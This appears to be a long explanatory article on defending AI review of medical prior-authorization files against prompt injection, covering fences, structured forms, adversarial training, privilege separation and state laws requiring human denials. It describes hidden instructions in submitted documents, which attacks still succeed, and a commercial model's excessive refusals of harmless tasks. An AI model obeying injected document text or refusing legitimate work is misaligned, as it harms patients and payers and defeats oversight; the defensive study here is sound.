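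The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's memory that even the computer's operator can't read. At the start, the processor computes a fingerprint of the model, the scoring rubric and the instructions, and signs it. The agency has already published a list of approved fingerprints. An outside auditor can check the signed fingerprint against this list to confirm that the approved versions ran, without seeing the model or the rubric.

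Finally, the environment signs a record of the model's output, the time, the fingerprint, and hashes of the original file, the converted file and the complete model input. The record goes into a log that exposes any later change. A human panel sees the model's scores beside the original proposal, makes the funding decision and notes where it disagrees with them.

In a dispute over a denied stimulator, such a record could help establish whether the model received the psychological evaluation. The payer would need to keep both the converted file, to show what it contained, and its hash, to confirm that it is the right file.

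Bicakci's design is a proposal without measured results, and Bicakci stresses that the signed record doesn't prove an evaluation was fair or correct. The conversion happens outside the protected environment, so an auditor has to trust the log from that stage. An agency that maintains its own list of approved versions has a conflict of interest, and Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold the list.

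Medical claims would require two changes. The payer's version of the standard form must include page images, because a text-only form would lose X-rays and any page that exists only as a picture. Payers also have less to keep secret. Medicare's coverage rule for stimulators is public, and the surgeon needs to know it to show that her patient qualifies.

### What to do with a flagged file

Suppose the patient's psychological evaluation is genuine, but another practice faxed it to the surgeon's office, which then scanned the fax. The invisible text in the scan doesn't match the payer's OCR output, so the check flags the file. The payer can reject the file, send it to a person, or clean it and continue.

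Rejection is simple and keeps doubtful text away from the model. If the notice names the unreadable page, the clinic knows what to fix. But the clinic may have no better copy, and the patient stays in pain while it looks for one. If the payer records the rejection as a dismissal, her case may not appear in its denial figures. Clinics with old equipment would suffer most. Barach makes a similar point about job applicants, whose unusual formatting often reflects the tools they can afford, and recommends sending flagged files to a person.

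A person looking at the page image can often tell quickly that a flagged page is only smudged. The main risk to the patient is the delay while the claim waits for that review, especially if the detector produces 40,000 false alarms a month. The flag may also bias the medical decision, because a clinician who sees "possible manipulation" on a file may distrust a genuine evaluation. It would be safer for one employee to check the document and clear the flag before a clinician reads the file.

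Cleaning the file and continuing is fastest, and it works well for harmless leftovers from a template. For the badly scanned evaluation, it could be the most harmful choice. If the software deletes the clinic's text because it doesn't match the page, and OCR recovers only a few words, a clinician may sign a denial for a missing evaluation. To prevent this, the plain copy should mark the page as unreadable, and the payer should not deny a request for missing evidence until someone has checked the original page. Cleaning also lets a dishonest provider try again without consequences unless somebody reads the log.

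A payer can handle different flags differently. If the hidden text only repeats what is on the page, the file can go straight to the model. If a page is unreadable, a person should look at the original and, if necessary, ask the clinic for a better copy. If hidden text adds an instruction or a medical fact, the payer should block automatic approval and send the text to an investigator, while a clinician decides the patient's request from the visible record.

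### Records from verified sources

Payers could avoid some of these problems by getting records from a source they can verify. If the payer's software retrieves a note directly from the clinic's record system, there is no fax to misread, and a billing company can't alter the file on the way. The payer also knows which system the note came from. The note could still be false, however, and its free-text fields could still contain instructions meant for the model.

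Digital signatures can also help verify documents. Under CMS requirements, an electronic signature on a claims attachment must verify the signer's identity, show that nobody has changed the document since it was signed, and prevent the signer from denying having signed it. A picture of a handwritten signature doesn't reliably meet any of these requirements.

The HHS rule on claims attachments allows whoever submits the claim, or an authorized delegate, to sign, so the signer need not be the doctor who wrote the note. A valid signature from a biller identifies who vouched for the package, which would help an investigator, but it doesn't prove that a clinician ever saw the patient. The signature also covers any hidden text in the file. The payer has to check the signature on the original file, because cleaning changes the file and the signature will no longer match.

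Payers and providers must follow the rule from May 2028. It lets payers decide when to require a signature, but they can't demand more of an electronic signature on these attachments than the standard does. Providers that don't send claims attachments electronically can keep using fax or mail.

The standard format will help payers match documents to claims. It includes the payer's claim number and the document type, so software can spot an operation note filed under the wrong claim. The format won't do much to standardize what the documents contain. Commenters told HHS that only 13 of the roughly 106 document types the guide recognizes have defined templates. They gave a physician's letter as one example of a document without a clear template, and that letter is the part of the stimulator file that is easiest to slant.

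The HHS rule leaves out prior authorization, but a separate 2024 CMS rule requires private Medicare plans, Medicaid and plans on the federal insurance marketplace to support electronic prior authorization through FHIR. FHIR is a standard that lets health software exchange individual pieces of data instead of whole documents. The CMS rule's list of payers doesn't include Original Medicare, which runs WISeR.

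ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the federal office that oversees certification of health record software, also removes or revises some of the certification criteria starting in late December 2026. The office had proposed broader changes a year earlier but scaled them back, according to Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. A payer that wants to retrieve records directly should test what each clinic's system can send rather than assume that certification guarantees it.

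### What passes through

Cleaning can remove text that a reader wouldn't see, but it has to leave the visible text unchanged. In Barach's test, 12 of the 72 manipulated résumés still succeeded after all the filters had run, because the filters didn't recognize reworded instructions. The "model" in that test was a simple program that obeyed any instruction it recognized, so the result measures how well the filters worked and can't predict how often a real model would obey.

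All four résumés that Barach's detector missed had their instructions in plain view. Barach argues that attackers risk being caught either way, because software can detect hidden instructions and a human reader can see visible ones. That holds only if a human reads the file, which doesn't happen with automatic approvals.

False statements are even harder to stop at this stage. The men in Minnesota used ChatGPT to write client notes that would probably have passed all of these checks, because the lies were in the visible text.

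## Limiting what a document can make the model do

No check on incoming files catches everything, so a payer should assume that some hostile text will reach the reviewing model. How much harm the text does depends on how the payer presents it to the model, which answers the model can give, how the model's developer trained it, and which other systems the model can use.

### Keeping submissions apart from instructions

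Channel separation means marking where the payer's instructions end and the provider's documents begin. The easiest way to build a model's input, pasting the documents straight after the instructions, leaves that boundary unmarked. In *ResumeShield*, Barach's software filters the submitted file, then puts the remaining text between two fixed markers, known as a fence. The operator's instructions label the fenced text as untrusted and forbid the model to follow any instructions inside it. The software also deletes any copy of the markers from the submitted text, so an applicant can't close the fence early and write outside it. For the spinal cord stimulator request, the payer's instructions and the coverage rule would go outside the fence, and the surgeon's letter, the clinic notes and the scan report would go inside.

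Barach tested each part of the design on the same 72 manipulated résumés. Half used well-known kinds of wording, and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filters. An attack counted as a success only if the instruction changed the outcome compared with the same résumé without it. The screening program had to obey the instruction, raise the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or move the candidate into the top category.

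| Defences switched on | Successful attacks out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Removing suspicious wording | 44 |
| Removing text a reader can't see | 24 |
| All filters | 12 |
| Fence only | 0 |
| All filters and the fence | 0 |

The zeros are little evidence of how real models would behave, because the simple program that stood in for a language model always obeys instructions outside the fence and never those inside it, so the fence could not fail. Barach acknowledges that a fence will only partly work on a commercial model without special training. In Tomazini and colleagues' experiment on medical manuscripts, a warning alone made hidden text less effective with real models but did not stop it. A fence adds clear boundaries to such a warning and may work better, but a payer should expect some attacks to succeed.

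Filtering and fencing took less than half a millisecond per document and added about 55 tokens to the model's input. The documents averaged only 462 characters, but even for forty pages of notes, these steps would take far less time than the model's review. A payer therefore has no reason to fence only suspicious files.

The released version of *ResumeShield* can't read PDFs, so a payer would have to add PDF support. A fence also doesn't protect against a false trial report, because the model is supposed to treat the report as evidence.

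### Facts from the model, decisions from fixed rules

A payer can go further and take the decision away from the model. The model only fills in a form with facts from the file, and ordinary software applies the coverage rule to the form. An injected instruction to approve the request then has no effect, because the form has no field for approval.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested a similar arrangement with two models. One reads the untrusted text but can't act on it. The second model, which takes the actions, receives only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list that the developer fixed in advance, none of which can carry an instruction.

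| Task | Attacks that worked, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The bug-fixing system succeeded a third less often because repairs often depend on details that don't fit into a form. Coverage decisions probably fall somewhere between these tasks, since a pain score fits easily into a field but a surgeon's reasons for choosing open surgery may not.

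The zeros apply only to injected commands, and Jacob and colleagues note that their method doesn't stop false information. In the shopping test, they turned each customer review into two scores and took the median across reviews, so one dishonest reviewer had little influence. A payer can't use that protection when one provider supplies the whole file.

### The stimulator request under this design

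For the stimulator request, the form and rules could look like this:

| Fact | What the model may enter | What the fixed rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A code from a list | Checks it against the coverage rule and the request form |
| Earlier treatments | Type, dates, and "failed", "helped", "unsuitable" or "not stated" | Checks that other treatments failed or were unsuitable |
| Psychological and physical screening | A date for each, or "not found" | Checks that both took place before the request |
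| Average pain before and during the trial | Two numbers from 0 to 10 | Calculates the reduction and compares it with 50% |
| Recovery of function | Yes, no or "not found" | Requires "yes" |
| Reason the leads can't go through a needle | A choice from a list, or "other" | Sends "other" to a clinician |

For every entry, the model also gives the page number and the exact words it relied on, and software checks that those words appear on that page. If a fact is missing or a quotation doesn't match, the software sends the request to a person rather than approving or denying it. The badly scanned psychological evaluation, for example, would be marked "not found" and go to a person.

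Suppose the accurate notes give an average pain score of 7.5 before the trial and 6.0 during it. The rule calculates a reduction of (7.5 − 6.0) ÷ 7.5, or 20%, and withholds approval because this is below the 50% threshold. Injected text can't change the arithmetic or the threshold, because the model controls neither.

An injected passage could still make the model enter a score of 3.0 instead of 6.0, which would give a reduction of 60%. If no page contains the false score, the quotation check fails and a person sees the file. But if the injected passage includes the false score, the check will pass. The payer can make this harder by accepting quotations only from visible text in the trial report, so that the false score would have to appear where a clinician or auditor could see it.

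Omissions are harder to catch. Injected text might make the model leave out a note that physical therapy was helping, and the software would miss this because it checks only the quotations the model supplies, which could all be accurate. To find the note, a person would have to reread the file, or a second model would have to search it for evidence against coverage.

A letter that reports only the patient's best day is a smaller problem if the form asks for an average from the clinic's notes. But a fabricated trial report with an average of 3.0 passes every check, because the model extracts the number correctly, the quotation matches, and the arithmetic is right. The rule then approves the request.

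Forms may encourage this kind of fraud. Job applicants hide false or padded qualifications in résumés far more often than they hide commands, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is partly because screening software often sorts résumés into fields before scoring them. That step is likely to drop a command but keep a false skill, which then counts toward the score. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a payer that adopts forms should expect fewer injected commands and more false facts in the fields that decide payment.

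### How well the form and the rules work

A program with fixed rules can follow a written procedure more accurately than a language model. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for applying cancer treatment guidelines in which a model extracts the patient's details, a program follows the guideline, and the model writes the treatment plan. In one test, the program and the model received identical patient details, including the correct cancer stage, and had to pick the guideline scenario that matched the doctors' plan. The program was right in 79.9% of cases and the model, with its best prompt, in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help.

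The whole system was also fast, needing two model calls and 1.1 seconds per case on a set of multiple-choice guideline questions. A method in which several models discuss each case needed about 21 calls and 152 seconds for almost the same accuracy. But a single model call was nearly as accurate (68.8%, against 69.7% for the rule-based system) and took 0.9 seconds. The rules made a bigger difference on a second benchmark, where agreement with the guideline's conclusion rose from 83% to 96% and the time per case fell from 50 to 15 seconds.

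The weak point was the model's extraction of facts. The program picked the right scenario in 67.0% of cases when it relied on details the model had extracted, but in only 24.7% when it received a free-text profile and the model's own guess at the cancer stage. Even the full system identified the exact stage in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the language. Lu and colleagues used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current leading models would probably do better. They also didn't test manipulated records. Still, a payer should measure how accurately its model fills in each field, because a rule applied correctly to a wrong fact can still produce a wrong decision.

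Requiring quotations can also prevent a bill from being approved. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to check bills against clinical notes. Ordinary software checks codes, quantities and pairs of services that a provider can't bill together. A model then decides whether the notes support each item, contradict it or lack a required detail. The system discards any finding of support or contradiction that comes without an exact quotation, and it can't approve the bill while a finding is missing.

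The team tested four models on 36 invented cases based on the German fee schedule, comparing the system with a single prompt that asked the model to do everything. Across the four models, the system wrongly accepted 6 bills and the single prompt wrongly accepted 16. However, the system got fewer cases right overall, 111 out of 144 compared with 118 for the single prompt. Most of the reduction in wrong acceptances came from one model, which wrongly accepted 14 bills with the single prompt and 5 with the system. The strongest model did better with the single prompt.

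Across the system and a variant of it, the quotation requirement discarded 21 findings, 19 of which were correct. In one case, the bill included an examination that, according to the notes, the doctor had not done. The model detected this but gave no quotation, so the system marked the case as impossible to evaluate instead of rejecting the bill. Errors like these create more work for a payer's staff and longer waits for patients.

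Hölter and colleagues point out that their check only confirms that the quoted words are in the notes, not that they are relevant, so even a single matching letter would pass. A payer could require the quotation to contain the extracted number or date, and have staff compare a sample of quotations with the entries they are meant to support.

Giving the models an explicit list of the details the notes must contain for each service was more clearly useful. The four models together recognized 44 of 56 cases of missing information with the list and 29 without it.

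*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) describes using a language model to turn an insurer's coverage text into executable rules for each procedure code. One example rule covers virtual care if the visit is live, uses audio and video, and takes place at home. The model that drafts the rules reads only the insurer's own policy, so a provider cannot inject instructions, but a badly drafted rule affects every patient who needs that procedure.

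Writing a rule as code also forces the payer to settle questions that the original text leaves open. The 1995 Medicare rule, for example, sets no percentage for pain relief, but if a programmer writes "at least 50%", every patient with 40% relief automatically fails. A clinician and a lawyer should approve each rule, and the payer should record which version it applied to each request.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

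Fences and forms work around the model's tendency to follow instructions in documents, but developers can also try to train that tendency out. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) improve on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method they describe as the previous best defence of this kind.

Both methods train the model on examples that contain a trusted task and some untrusted text with an instruction inserted into it. Each example comes with a good answer, which does the trusted task, and a bad answer, which follows the inserted instruction. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, while keeping the model close enough to its original behaviour to stay useful.

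Meta-SecAlign does this by comparing the new model with the original model's behaviour on the manipulated text. But the original model often obeys the inserted instruction, so this comparison holds the new model close to the very behaviour that the training is meant to remove. SecPO instead compares the new model's behaviour on the manipulated text with the original's behaviour on the clean text:

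margin = log [P(good | manipulated) ÷ P(bad | manipulated)] − log [P₀(good | clean) ÷ P₀(bad | clean)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

P is the probability that the new model gives a particular answer, and P₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how close training keeps the new model to the original. Training reduces the loss by increasing the margin, which is positive only if the new model prefers the good answer on the manipulated text more strongly than the original did on the clean text. Meta-SecAlign uses "manipulated" instead of "clean" in the second half of the formula, which makes a positive margin much easier to reach.

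SecPO also trains the model on stronger attacks. For each example, a second model generates variations of the inserted instruction and a third scores how well they work. This repeats for up to 240 attempts, and the first model then trains on the most effective variation.

Published defences against prompt injection have often weakened when attackers adapted to them. The table compares three versions of Qwen3.6-27B and includes tests with attacks that adapt to the model. The first four rows show the share of attacks that succeeded.

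| Test | No special training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo office tasks, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Following instructions, worst of three adaptive attacks | 100% | 94.0% | 13.3% |
| DTaP, 1,838 realistic tasks, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Average score on six ordinary benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

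On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign had a failure rate of 2.2% against fixed attacks and 78.8% against a persistent attacker. A supplier that tested it only with fixed attacks could truthfully advertise the lower rate.

One DTaP test resembles a manipulated medical file. The model had to diagnose a simulated patient, and an instruction was inserted to make it give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The SecPO model correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids, while the Meta-SecAlign model gave the wrong answer. In 481 tests where the inserted instruction was similar to the real task, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. These tests are the most relevant to payers, because a dishonest provider wants the model to do its usual job but reach a different answer.

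SecPO did not reduce the model's scores on ordinary work, so its main drawback is the computing time it needs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 data-centre processors, or 288 processor-hours. Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks from that run to train the larger Qwen model in 56 processor-hours. They have published the models and the training data, and a compressed version runs on a single high-end graphics card. This helps a payer that runs its own model. A payer that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way and depends on the developer to do it.

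Resistance to manipulation may make some commercial models refuse legitimate work. On one benchmark of harmless tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals. If a reviewing model refused to process a genuine clinic note, the patient would have to wait until someone noticed.

The attacks that still worked against SecPO often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also completed the user's task correctly. So even when the model produces a complete and sensible-looking form, a payer can't assume the file was harmless. Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved and recommend combining trained models with other defences.

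### Restricting what the model can reach

Even if a model follows an injected instruction, it can do only what its software permits. To fill in the stimulator form, it needs only the documents for one request and somewhere to write its answers, not the ability to issue payments, change claims, send messages or search other patients' records. A separate program that never reads the documents can handle payment.

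*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measures the effect of such a split in an AI assistant that handles email. The test used 649 attacks that had all worked when one model both read and sent email. When one model could only read and another could only send, two of the attacks worked. When the sending model also received only selected fields instead of the original message, none did. The reading model can't send anything, whatever an email contains, because the software doesn't give it a function for sending.

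A test in a medical setting had more mixed results. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) redesigned an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original design, a single model had access to all the data and tools. The new design divided the work among several models, each with only the data and tools for its own step. It also blocked any tool that wasn't on a model's list, screened incoming text and kept no conversation history between requests. Kearns tried the same 40 attacks on both designs with five small commercial models, for 200 trials per design.

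| Attack | Successes, original design | Successes, new design |
|---|---|---|
| Text in reference records that the model looks up | 31 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Text in the patient's clinical notes | 42 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| *The same trials, grouped by the attacker's goal* | | |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
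| Change the diagnosis, through reference records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis, through clinical notes | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The new design never revealed a patient's record, whereas the original did so seven times. Tool misuse fell mostly because of the restrictions, not because the models behaved better. In six of the seven cases that the new design fixed, the model still tried to use the tool, but the software blocked it.

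Attacks through clinical notes still changed the diagnosis almost as often as before. These attacks need no extra access, because the model's task already includes reading the notes and reporting a diagnosis. A payer faces the same problem when a manipulated file makes the model enter a false pain score in the correct field.

Kearns also found that the original design kept part of the model's input in the user's browser, where a logged-in user could alter it. These attacks succeeded in 59 of 100 trials. The new design builds the input on the server, so users can no longer alter it in the browser. An auditor should check that a provider portal does the same.

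The new design raised the share of correct reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. Typical waiting times increased by 7 to 22 seconds for ordinary reports and by 5 to 72 seconds for Covid-19 reports, delays that hardly matter to a payer with three days to answer. For four of the five models, the cost per report changed by between −6% and +20%. For the smallest model, it rose by 51% on Covid-19 reports.

The improvement can be credited only to the redesign as a whole. Text screening and the tool lists each account for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that the new design stopped, and Kearns could not attribute the other 31 to any one measure. The original design also gave the model unusually broad access, so a payer that already limits its model's access should expect a smaller improvement. Kearns ran each attack only once per model and was the only person who scored the results.

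Even if a payer restricts the reviewing model perfectly, it can lose money when a completed form triggers automatic approval. Kearns proposes sending important values from trusted sources to the final report without passing them through the language model, but has not tested this. For the stimulator, software could block automatic approval unless the payer's own claims data include a separate bill for the trial electrode. But that check would not reveal that a real trial reduced the patient's pain by 20% instead of 60%.

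## Choosing which decisions a clinician must make

A completed form can trigger an automatic approval, so a payer has to decide which outcomes require a clinician. Many insurers face this choice. Mello and colleagues report that in the state regulators' survey of 93 insurers, 37% said they used AI for prior authorization and 44% for claims adjudication.

### Four ways to divide the work

A payer can use the model only to summarize each file and have a clinician decide every request. It can let the model approve requests but send everything else to a clinician. It can also have the model recommend approval or denial and a clinician sign the result, or it can let the model decide alone.

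The table compares these arrangements for 10,000 requests, with an assumed approval rate of 93%. Private Medicare plans approved roughly that share of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. The reading times, 20 minutes for a full record and two minutes for a summary, are invented.

| What the model does | Clinicians' time | Wait for an approval | Main danger to patients | Main opening for fraud |
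|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes only | 3,333 hours with full records, 333 with summaries | Days | The summary omits evidence | A clinician trusts a manipulated summary |
| Approves but can't deny | 233 hours for 700 files | Seconds | Needless treatment after a wrong approval | Nobody reads the approved files |
| Recommends, and a clinician signs | 333 to 3,333 hours | Days | A clinician signs a wrong denial unread | A clinician signs a wrong approval unread |
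| Decides alone | None | Seconds | Nobody checks a denial before it goes out | Nobody reads any file |

Most requests end in approval, which is the best argument for letting software approve them. Doing so would save about 3,100 of the 3,333 hours and spare most patients the wait.

Whether it is safer to have a clinician sign every decision depends on how many hours the payer sets aside for review. With a budget of 333 hours, clinicians sign based on summaries rather than full files, and they usually won't catch a manipulated or careless summary. A model that only summarizes has the same weakness. If it reports that the file for the spinal cord stimulator request contains no psychological evaluation, that statement is in effect a recommendation to deny.

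There is also a case for letting the model decide alone. Human reviewers make frequent errors too, as Stanford Health Policy notes, so a hurried clinician's sign-off may delay a decision without making it more accurate. An insurer could support this argument by publishing error rates for its software and its clinicians, but the data needed to judge whether AI improves these decisions are not public. Many states now prohibit a model from denying claims on medical necessity grounds by itself.

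### What state laws require a person to do

Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, joining six that already had them, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article by RISE, a trade organisation for health plans. The table lists what the main laws require a person to do. Four rows are based on the legislation itself: California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), Texas's Senate Bill 815, Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) and Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026). The other rows rely on summaries by RISE, National Law Review (for Iowa) and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) (for Alabama and Indiana).

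| State | What a person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California | A competent licensed clinician decides medical necessity after considering the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | January 2025 |
| Texas | A person makes the denial, because software may not make it "wholly or partly" | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Washington | A licensed clinician makes the denial after considering the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | June 2026 |
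| Arizona | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgment | July 2026 |
| Iowa | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the decision to deny or downgrade | July 2026 |
| Indiana | A health care professional reviews the medical record before the insurer lowers a billing code on the basis of AI alone | July 2026 |
| Alabama | The insurer certifies each year that its AI doesn't rely on group data or discriminate, and that it monitors accuracy | October 2026 |
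| Colorado | A qualified professional reviews each medical necessity denial before it goes out | January 2027 |
| Georgia | A licensed provider reviews and approves each denial | January 2027 |
| Utah | A reviewer bases each denial on independent medical judgment | January 2027 |
| Illinois | A person checks each lowered billing code against the official coding guidelines | January 2028 |

Most of these laws concern denials, and Washington's expressly allows algorithms to "process and approve" requests. California's is less clear. It lets a health plan's ordinary staff approve requests but reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which, read literally, could include an approval. According to RISE's summary, Georgia's law prohibits coverage decisions based solely on AI. If the statute is that broad, it would cover approvals too, so a payer there should check the wording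 before automating them.

The Texas law does not make clear whether a model may recommend a denial that a clinician then signs. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred software from suggesting a denial or assisting with one. The final law dropped that language, which suggests legislators meant to allow some assistance. But a clinician who adopts the model's reasoning has arguably let the software "partly" make the denial. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the Texas law as a ban on automated denials without human oversight, but the statute does not contain that qualification about oversight. To be safe, a payer in Texas could have clinicians reach their own conclusion before they see the model's.

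Arizona's law does not mention AI. The Arizona Legislature first drafted a ban on using AI in denials that involve medical judgment, then, according to the AMA, replaced it with a general duty on the medical director. The director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", whether a model, a nurse or a contractor. This wording is harder to evade by renaming the software. But it requires the director to review "the denial", not the record, so a payer might claim that reading a summary is enough.

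Several of the laws also restrict delay, which affects how payers handle suspicious files. Washington's law prohibits using AI as the sole means to "deny, delay, or modify" care. If a program holds the stimulator request because the scanned evaluation looks odd, and nobody opens the file for a week, the payer may have broken the law without denying anything. Having a person promptly confirm each hold would reduce that risk. Texas gives payers more freedom to hold suspicious files because its law exempts fraud detection.

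Indiana regulates how both providers and insurers use AI. Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* reports that providers there can't use AI to submit a claim unless a person involved in developing the claim has reviewed it. That would make it harder for a clinic to blame its billing software for a false note. Mondaq also reports that any human employee or contractor may do the insurer's review of the record, whereas Holland & Knight specify a health care professional. An Indiana insurer needs to check the statute to find out which is correct, because the answer determines whom it has to hire.

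More rules are likely. In September 2026, Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee health plans, and its comptroller, Sean Scanlon, asked legislators to apply similar rules to all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

### Federal programmes and employer plans

State insurance laws generally don't govern Medicare Advantage, the private Medicare plans. According to KFF, federal rules bar these plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances, and require a health care professional to review every denial based on medical necessity. CMS declined to add further AI safeguards in its rule for 2026, according to RISE. Mello and colleagues point out that the existing rules don't require plans to have any process for ensuring compliance. In Original Medicare, the WISeR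 pilot separately requires a clinician to review each denial.

Medicaid managed care plans must have "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny a service. The federal regulation doesn't mention AI, so it leaves the states' contracts with the plans to determine how far that person may rely on a model.

The biggest gap is in employer coverage. Most workers with such coverage are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself and often hires an insurer to process them. The federal law ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance rules, so two patients in Seattle with the same insurer's logo on their cards could have different rights to a human decision. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF notes that no guidance explains what this means when AI is involved. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, adds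 that ERISA offers patients limited remedies.

### The effort to limit state AI laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The White House has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving states' general power to prevent fraud and protect consumers. A rule that a doctor must make each denial could count as either a cumbersome AI law or a consumer protection. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues that the order will weaken enforcement of such rules and push states towards less meaningful ones.

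In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as targeting laws related to AI development. Human-review laws might survive, depending on the final wording, because they govern how insurers use AI, not how companies develop it. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, by late September, Congress looked unlikely to act on AI before the midterm elections.

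Governors in 22 states had signed 33 bills on AI in health care by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a payer has to follow these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### The approvals that nobody reads

Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argued that only physicians should deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). That is a good reason to keep software from refusing patients. But a dishonest provider wants an approval, and Washington's law doesn't require a person to read the files a payer approves.

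Suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests carry an injected instruction, and 20 of these are approved automatically because of it. Clinicians who read only the 700 files the model didn't approve will see none of the 20. At $10,000 a request, the payer loses $200,000, and nothing unusual appears in its records.

Auditing a random sample of approvals is of limited help. A 5% sample of the 9,300 approved files is 465 files, which would take clinicians 155 hours to read and would include, on average, one of the 20 manipulated files. There is a 36% chance that it would include none (0.95²⁰). For a 95% chance of including at least one, the payer would have to sample about 14% of approvals, or 1,300 files. These figures assume that auditors recognise every manipulated file they open. If they miss half, the chance that the 5% audit finds none rises to 60%.

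The 80 injections that failed may be more useful, because they are among the 700 files that clinicians read. If the document check shows clinicians any text that doesn't appear on the visible page, some will notice the instructions. The payer can then review its earlier approvals for the same providers, but only if someone follows up on the discovery instead of just denying the request.

An insurer that discovers manipulation after approving a claim may not be able to recover the money. In Washington, an insurer can't withdraw an approval after the patient has received the care, unless the approval rested on a "material misrepresentation" or the coverage lawfully ended. A fabricated trial report would surely qualify as a misrepresentation. An injected instruction is less certain to qualify, because the clinic notes may still be accurate. The insurer could argue that hiding a message to its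 software is itself a deception, and the provider could reply that nothing in the file misstated the patient's condition. If the model misread a file that no one had tampered with, the insurer has to pay. The rule makes sense because it protects patients who had surgery in reliance on an approval, but it also means that an insurer should do its checking before it issues the approval.

Clinicians can read a small share of requests before approval. Suppose that 500 of the 9,300 approvals are for costly implants that depend on free-text notes, and that 15 of the 20 successful injections are among them because implants bring in the most money. Reading all 500 before approval would take 167 hours, only slightly more than the random audit, and would put 15 manipulated files in front of a person instead of one. The other 485 patients would wait longer, although Washington's three-day deadline for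 an ordinary electronic request limits the delay. Dishonest providers would eventually learn which services get a human reader and move to others, so the payer should also keep a smaller random sample.

A clinician should read the record for the stimulator request whether the model recommends approval or denial. The operation is expensive and hard to undo, and the decisive facts are in notes that the provider controls. A request that the payer can decide from codes and its own claims data is a better candidate for automatic approval.

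### Whether the clinician really decides

When criticized for AI denials, insurers say that medical professionals make the final decision and that software only assists them. KFF reports that many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical questions. The insurers' reply has some merit. Reviewers worked from summaries by nurses and clerks long before language models existed, and a model that finds the right page among forty may leave a doctor more time to think about it.

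Whether a clinician really makes the decision depends on what they saw and how free they were to disagree. Mello and colleagues call weak review a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They worry that AI summaries may influence reviewers and that insurers may press reviewers to follow AI recommendations to cut costs. Claims staff often lack clinical training, work under extreme time pressure and may struggle to spot a model's errors. Doctors can also sign denials without meaningful review when no language model is involved. The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx program alleges that doctors signed denials in batches.

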